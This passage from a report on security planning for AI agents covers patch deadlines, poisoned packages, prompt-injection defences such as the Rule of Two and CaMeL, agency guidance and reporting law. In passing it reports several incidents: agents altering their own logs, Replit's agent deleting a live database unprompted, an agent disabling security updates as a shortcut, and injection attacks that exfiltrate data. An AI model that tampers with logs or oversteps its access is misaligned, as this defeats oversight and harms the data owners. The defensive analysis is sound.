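The field for login tokens is risky. LiteLLM first traced its October compromise to tokens in a service's logs, and a collection of incident reports containing working tokens would be an even better target. Recording an identifier for each token instead would usually be enough to show which account the agent had used. Pustozerova and colleagues recognise the general problem and distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the evidence it should disclose, but they don't specify which evidence belongs in each group.

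They also warn that agents or attackers may tamper with the evidence, and they want records that nobody can change unnoticed. An agent can alter its own logs, as METR found OpenAI's agents doing on a small scale. An attacker who knows the reporting rules could design an attack to fall outside them, or attack a company to force it to publish confidential details in its report. Replacing free text with coarse categories would reduce that danger, but would also hide some of the differences that investigators need.

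The scheme is preliminary: it is based on expert opinion and has not been tested on real incidents, and its designers have not decided which fields should be compulsory. Nobody knows yet how long a company should keep such detailed logs or what storing them would cost. The proposed fields do not record how many tasks the company's agents completed without trouble or how many attacks its defences stopped. Even if every company filled in the form correctly, somebody would have to collect those two numbers separately to calculate how often tasks go wrong or attacks succeed.

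## What the evidence means for security planning

Nobody can yet calculate how often agents cause harm, so companies have to plan their security without that figure. Each kind of evidence can still support a different decision. Break-ins at agent servers show which flaws to patch and how fast. Poisoned packages show when an update is dangerous. Prompt injection has no patch and hardly any confirmed victims, so companies have to look at what researchers have made real products do, then decide how much an agent should be able to do once an injection succeeds.

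### Exposed servers and the three-day deadline

The attacks on Langflow and LiteLLM call for ordinary server security. A company needs a list of its agent servers that records each one's version, the keys it stores and whether it can be reached from the internet. If only staff use a server, the company can put it on a private network, so that people without access to that network can't send it requests. The other servers need to be patched quickly.

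For US civilian agencies, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) defines "quickly". The directive of 10 June does not bind private companies, national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems, although CISA encourages others to copy its approach. The deadline depends on four conditions:

- Strangers can reach the machine over a public network.
- The flaw is in the KEV catalogue.
- An attacker can automate every step of the attack.
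- A successful attack gives total control, not just partial control.

CISA publishes its answers on the last three for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out whether its own machine is exposed. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all sixteen combinations, which reduce to five rules:

| Conditions that hold | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
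| In the KEV catalogue, with at most one other condition | 14 days |
| Not in the catalogue, machine exposed, and either automation or total control | 14 days |
| Not in the catalogue, and either exposure alone or automation without exposure | 60 days |
| Not in the catalogue, not exposed and not automatable | Next major upgrade |

A flaw has a three-day deadline if it meets at least three of the four conditions, as Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, mentions that deadline only for flaws that meet all four. If a flaw with a three-day deadline is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

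Langflow's public workflow flaw would probably meet all four conditions on an exposed server. Before CISA listed it, it would have met three, which is enough to set a three-day deadline. But the first attack on a decoy came 20 hours after the advisory. An agency that counted three days from the advisory and patched at the last moment would have left its server open for another 52 hours. Taking the server off the internet would have ended the exposure immediately. It would also have extended the deadline to 60 days, but only until CISA listed the flaw. A listed flaw that attackers can exploit automatically and that gives them total control has a three-day deadline even on an internal machine.

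It is doubtful that agencies can meet these deadlines. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, and the median fix took 43 days, according to Verizon figures cited by CISA officials in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA hopes to free up time by letting less urgent patches wait. At one large agency, 1% of flaws would have needed a fix within three days, while about 60% could have waited for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, remains "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can manage it, according to Federal News Network.

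Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines, but CISA was already setting short deadlines in October. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October that agencies had two days left to fix exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. CISA was acting on evidence of exploitation before the extent of successful attacks was clear. Private companies may also face the new rules through their contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December.

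Wiley Rein's lawyers call the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and point out that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch. When an agent server has such a flaw, disconnecting the server is usually the best response.

Security teams have to start checking for intruders before they install a patch. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the steps CISA recommends. Within a day of a vulnerability's entry in the catalogue, agencies should save the contents of the machine's memory, which would disappear if it lost power, and then install the patch. They should finish a report on any intrusion within 72 hours.

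Patching a server doesn't disable keys that have already been stolen from it. On VulnCheck's decoy, the intruder's program for collecting keys needed only 20 seconds, so a company that finds an exposed, vulnerable Langflow server should assume that its keys have been copied. The company should first rebuild the server or make sure no intruder is still inside, and then replace the keys, because a remaining intruder could collect the new ones too. In October, an attacker got into LiteLLM with a key that the company had removed from public view in May but never revoked.

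CISA concedes that the directive focuses on the edge of the network. Intruders already inside mostly use valid credentials and weak settings, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026). An agent's stored keys are valid credentials, so a company that meets every patching deadline may still have its mailboxes compromised through one of those keys.

### Packages and tools

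Pinning versions, delaying updates and checking publishers protect against different attacks. Pinning Trivy's version would have kept the compromised one out of LiteLLM's build, and waiting a day before updating would have avoided LiteLLM's malicious releases on PyPI. Checking the publisher would have exposed postmark-mcp but not the LiteLLM releases, which the attackers published through the project's own account.

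Delaying updates conflicts with patching within three days. A workable exception is to install a security fix early if somebody first compares it with the project's public repository. That comparison would have caught the March versions of LiteLLM, which had no matching release on GitHub, but probably not the October version, which came from the project's own release system. The exception is therefore risky, and worth making mainly when attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the update fixes.

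The company should enforce these rules in the package manager or in an internal copy of the package library. Giving them to a coding agent as written instructions is much weaker, because the agent in the Downloads case tried to install malware when it followed another written instruction.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and verifying it regularly. For a remote MCP server, the customer can verify only the tool descriptions and the server's behaviour, so it is safer to give the server a token with very limited permissions. Skills need human review as well as a code scan.

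### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A company can't patch its mail assistant against every hidden instruction, but it can limit what the assistant is able to do when one works. The best-known rule of thumb, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), is that an agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

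The third condition is easy to overlook. In EchoLeak, loading an image was enough to carry data out, so Copilot didn't have to send an email. A company that stops its assistant from sending email therefore also has to deal with images, links, web searches and any connected tool that contacts an outside server.

In October 2025, Meta turned the idea into a design rule in *Agents Rule of Two*. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

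- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. Meta requires a person's approval or some other reliable check.

The main difference is in the last property. Willison's trifecta is about stealing data, whereas Meta's rule also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. Four cases show what each rule covers:

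| Case | Is the trifecta complete? | Does the Rule of Two require supervision? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden text makes an agent with no outside connection delete private files | No | Yes |
| Hidden text makes an agent with no private data publish spam | No | No |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database unprompted | No | No |

Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected that its diagram marked the combination in the spam case as safe. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Neither rule covers the Replit case, because no untrusted text was involved, so a company that satisfies the Rule of Two still needs backups and a separate live database.

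Limiting the rule to one session leaves the program exposed to memory poisoned in an earlier one. To fix this, the program would have to mark notes from outside sources as untrusted and treat them as untrusted input whenever it loads them.

Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how many uses the trifecta restricts. The office assistant, for example, can't send the client the signed contract without meeting all three conditions, so somebody has to approve the message first.

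Approval works only if the person reads what is on the screen. Developers already click "Trust" out of habit, and vendors are moving towards fewer approval requests. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made automatic approval the default in Claude Code on several plans. A request that shows the recipient and the attached file, and appears only when something is about to leave the company, is more likely to get a considered answer than one that appears before every step.

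### CaMeL

Software can also enforce the separation between instructions and data that a model lacks. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built such a system, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. With CaMeL, the office assistant would handle the contract like this:

1. One model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that fetches the client's email, finds out which contract it concerns, searches for the file and sends it to the client.
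2. A second model reads the email and returns the name of the contract. It has no tools, so an instruction in the email can't make it send anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks it against a policy, for example that the client may receive this file.

The first model never reads an order to forward confidential files, so the order has no effect on the program. The attacker can still influence the data, for example by getting the second model to return the name of another client's contract. Then only the policy prevents the wrong file from being sent. Somebody has to write these policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, the employee gets so many approval requests that she stops reading them.

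In the AgentDojo test environment, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest loss, though an earlier version of the paper reported that CaMeL completed only 67%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. Its "provable security" covers only the properties that the interpreter enforces, and it assumes that the policies are right. It doesn't cover a summary that misleads an employee because the original email was false.

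The defense limits an agent more when a model can't plan the job before reading anything untrusted. A model can easily plan "Send the client the signed contract" in advance, but for "Do whatever the client asks in this email", it has to read the email to know the steps.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) tested a similar design on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner wrote out all the possible steps, with alternatives, before the agent saw the screen. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the best models' performance, a much larger loss than in AgentDojo. Hidden text could no longer add steps, but an attacker could still alter the screen so that the agent chose a wrong step that the plan allowed.

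These results make CaMeL most attractive for routine jobs with a few fixed steps. A coding agent that has to read an error message before choosing its next step would lose much more of its usefulness under CaMeL.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the joint guidance of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. It sorts the risks into five groups:

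| Group | Typical problem |
|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job requires |
| Design and configuration | The program checks permissions once at startup and never again |
| Behaviour | The agent takes a harmful shortcut, such as disabling security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | One agent's error spreads to others that trust it |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which agent or decision caused the damage |

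The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, that rules out most of the assistants in this record, because they handle company mail and source code, which are sensitive. The agencies also give detailed advice on approving high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier work. They also suggest that, before automating a repetitive task, organisations ask whether it needs doing at all.

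Much of the rest concerns credentials and control. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, so that one stolen key doesn't give access to everything and investigators can tell agents apart. The keys should expire when the job is done, and the system should check permissions at every request. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself could be persuaded not to ask. Agents should have no write access to their logs, and a person should review any request to delete records. Such a review would have stopped the insider in the agencies' example, who had an update agent clean up the firewall logs. In July, a follow-up from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organisations may need a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

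The guidance contains about a hundred recommendations and doesn't rank them by cost or benefit. It lists as best practice secondary agents that check the main one, cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code, and narrow permissions, though a small company can easily manage only the last of these. As a general priority, the agencies advise organisations to value reversibility and containment above efficiency until standards mature.

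### How little is known about which controls work

The evidence that attacks work is much better than the evidence that defences do. The agencies write that the limits of current tests make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. No published study seems to have compared the losses of companies that use a particular control with those of similar companies that don't.

Laboratory tests have often overstated how well defences work. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A vendor's test against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well its filter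 would stop an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

The March attack on LiteLLM comes closest to a field test. Customers who stayed on a fixed version escaped and many of the others did not, and how the attack worked explains why. The installation that Forever Security blocked is a single case, reported only by the company that sells the software. In their replays, OpenAI and Anthropic tested safeguards only against incidents that both companies already understood.

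Some controls, such as limits on access, don't need a trial to show that they work. An attacker on the internet can't send a request to a server that isn't reachable from the internet, and an agent can't delete a database using a password it doesn't have. A company can check these limits on its own systems, but it has to take a filter's detection rate largely on trust, which is a good reason to spend money on limits first.

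### Reporting deadlines

After an incident, a company may have to notify the authorities before it knows whether an agent was responsible. None of the main laws sets a separate deadline for incidents involving agents. The deadline depends on who was affected, what the company does and how serious the incident was.

| Law | Who reports, and what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | Organisations responsible for personal data report breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware |
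| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Organisations in listed sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure report significant incidents | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of software and connected products report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents affecting their products' security, since 11 September 2026 | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report later |
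| US Securities and Exchange Commission, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed companies disclose material incidents | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models report critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

The GDPR counts accidental loss or destruction of personal data as a breach, so its breach rules can apply even without an attacker. If an agent at a European company deleted customers' records as Replit's did, the company might have to report it. Quickly restoring the records from backups could remove that duty by making a risk to those customers unlikely. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check the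 current text.

Under European Data Protection Board guidelines, an organisation counts as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has happened. It can send what it knows first and add details later, which helps when tracing a leak through an agent's logs takes weeks. A supplier that handles the data for a customer must notify the customer "without undue delay". Because that phrase sets no fixed deadline, the customer should specify a number of hours in the contract.

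The Cyber Resilience Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a malicious actor has used. A flaw that only a runaway agent had used might not trigger the reporting deadline for exploited flaws, though the damage could still count as a severe incident. SB 53 has a similar gap, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify under a narrower clause about models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

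A 2022 US law also requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Those duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

### An illustration with five risks

A hypothetical company with 150 employees has a Langflow server on the public internet that holds keys to its cloud account. Its email assistant can read email from outside the company and internal files, and can send messages. Its developers use coding agents, and one project's agent has access to a live database with daily backups.

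The company rates each risk from 1 to 5 for evidence, exposure and consequence, then multiplies the three numbers. The evidence rating uses the five grades, from a laboratory demonstration (1) to confirmed harm (5). Exposure is how easily the attack or accident could happen in the company's own systems, and consequence is how bad the result would be.

| Risk | Evidence | Exposure | Consequence | Score |
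|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in through the Langflow server | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Malicious package steals credentials | 5 | 3 | 5 | 75 |
| Hidden instruction makes the mail assistant leak files | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| Hostile text makes a coding agent run a command | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| Coding agent deletes live data unprompted | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |

The Langflow break-in gets a 4 because investigators have watched real attackers do it, though mostly on decoys. The mail assistant gets a 3 because Microsoft acknowledged EchoLeak but nobody has found a victim. The exposure and consequence figures are judgements about this company, and another company might reasonably choose different ones.

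Now suppose the company's finance director reads a missing incident record as a sign of low risk, and gives every risk without confirmed harm a 1 for evidence. A security engineer objects and gives a 5 to anything that somebody has shown to work on a real product. Their rankings are very different:

| Risk | Original rank | Finance director | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow server | 1st (100) | 3rd (25) | 1st (125) |
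| Malicious package | 2nd (75) | 1st (75) | 3rd (75) |
| Mail assistant | 3rd (60) | 4th (20) | 2nd (100) |
| Hostile text | 4th (48) | 5th (12) | 4th (60) |
| Deleted data | 5th (30) | 2nd (30) | 5th (30) |

The finance director's method ranks the accidental deletion of data with daily backups above an open server that anyone can take over with one request. The server is as exposed as before, and it scores lower only because its known intruders were caught on decoys. The mail assistant's fall to fourth place is even less justified, because a successful injection may leave no sign that anyone would notice or report.

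The engineer's method is also flawed, because it gives an attack that took a specialist team months the same evidence score as one that criminals carry out daily. A company that scored every conference demonstration this way would soon have more top priorities than its staff could handle.

The scores also leave out how much work each fix takes. Taking the Langflow server off the internet might be an afternoon's work and would cut its exposure from 5 to 1 and its score from 100 to 20. Malicious packages would then rank first on the original scores, and the mail assistant second. Replacing the keys takes longer, but the company has to do it whatever the ranking. Scores made by multiplying ratings like these only show the order of the risks, so a score of 60 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 30.

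### Documented harm or demonstrated possibility

Security teams have good reason to plan around documented harm, because budgets are limited, researchers publish far more attacks than criminals use, and most intruders still rely on stolen passwords and old flaws. CISA's directive partly follows this logic, since a KEV entry shortens the deadline for fixing nearly every flaw. Leaving a public server unpatched while spending the year on exotic injection attacks is a more common mistake than the reverse.

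Companies have reason to plan for possible attacks, not just documented ones, because attackers can move quickly and some attacks may never be recorded. Attackers reached Langflow within a day of the advisory, so a company that waited for a confirmed victim would have acted too late. CISA's directive gives three days to fix an exposed flaw whose exploitation can be automated and gives attackers total control, even if nobody is known to have exploited it. Confirmation could take much longer for attacks that use hidden instructions, since these rarely get CVE numbers and victims may never learn why their files leaked.

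How much a company should rely on the record of past attacks depends on whether a new attack would show up in it. Attacks on servers and packages usually leave traces in decoys, download counts and stolen files, so if none has been recorded against a particular flaw for a long time, that is some reason to fix others first. A lack of recorded prompt injection attacks is much weaker evidence of low risk. For prompt injection, a company should go by what researchers have shown to be possible, but favour measures that are useful even if the attacks never come. For example, taking away the coding agent's password to the live database protects the data from malicious instructions in a README, from a stolen key and from the agent's own mistakes. A filter that recognises injected text helps only against the README, so a company that can adopt just one of the two measures should remove the password.
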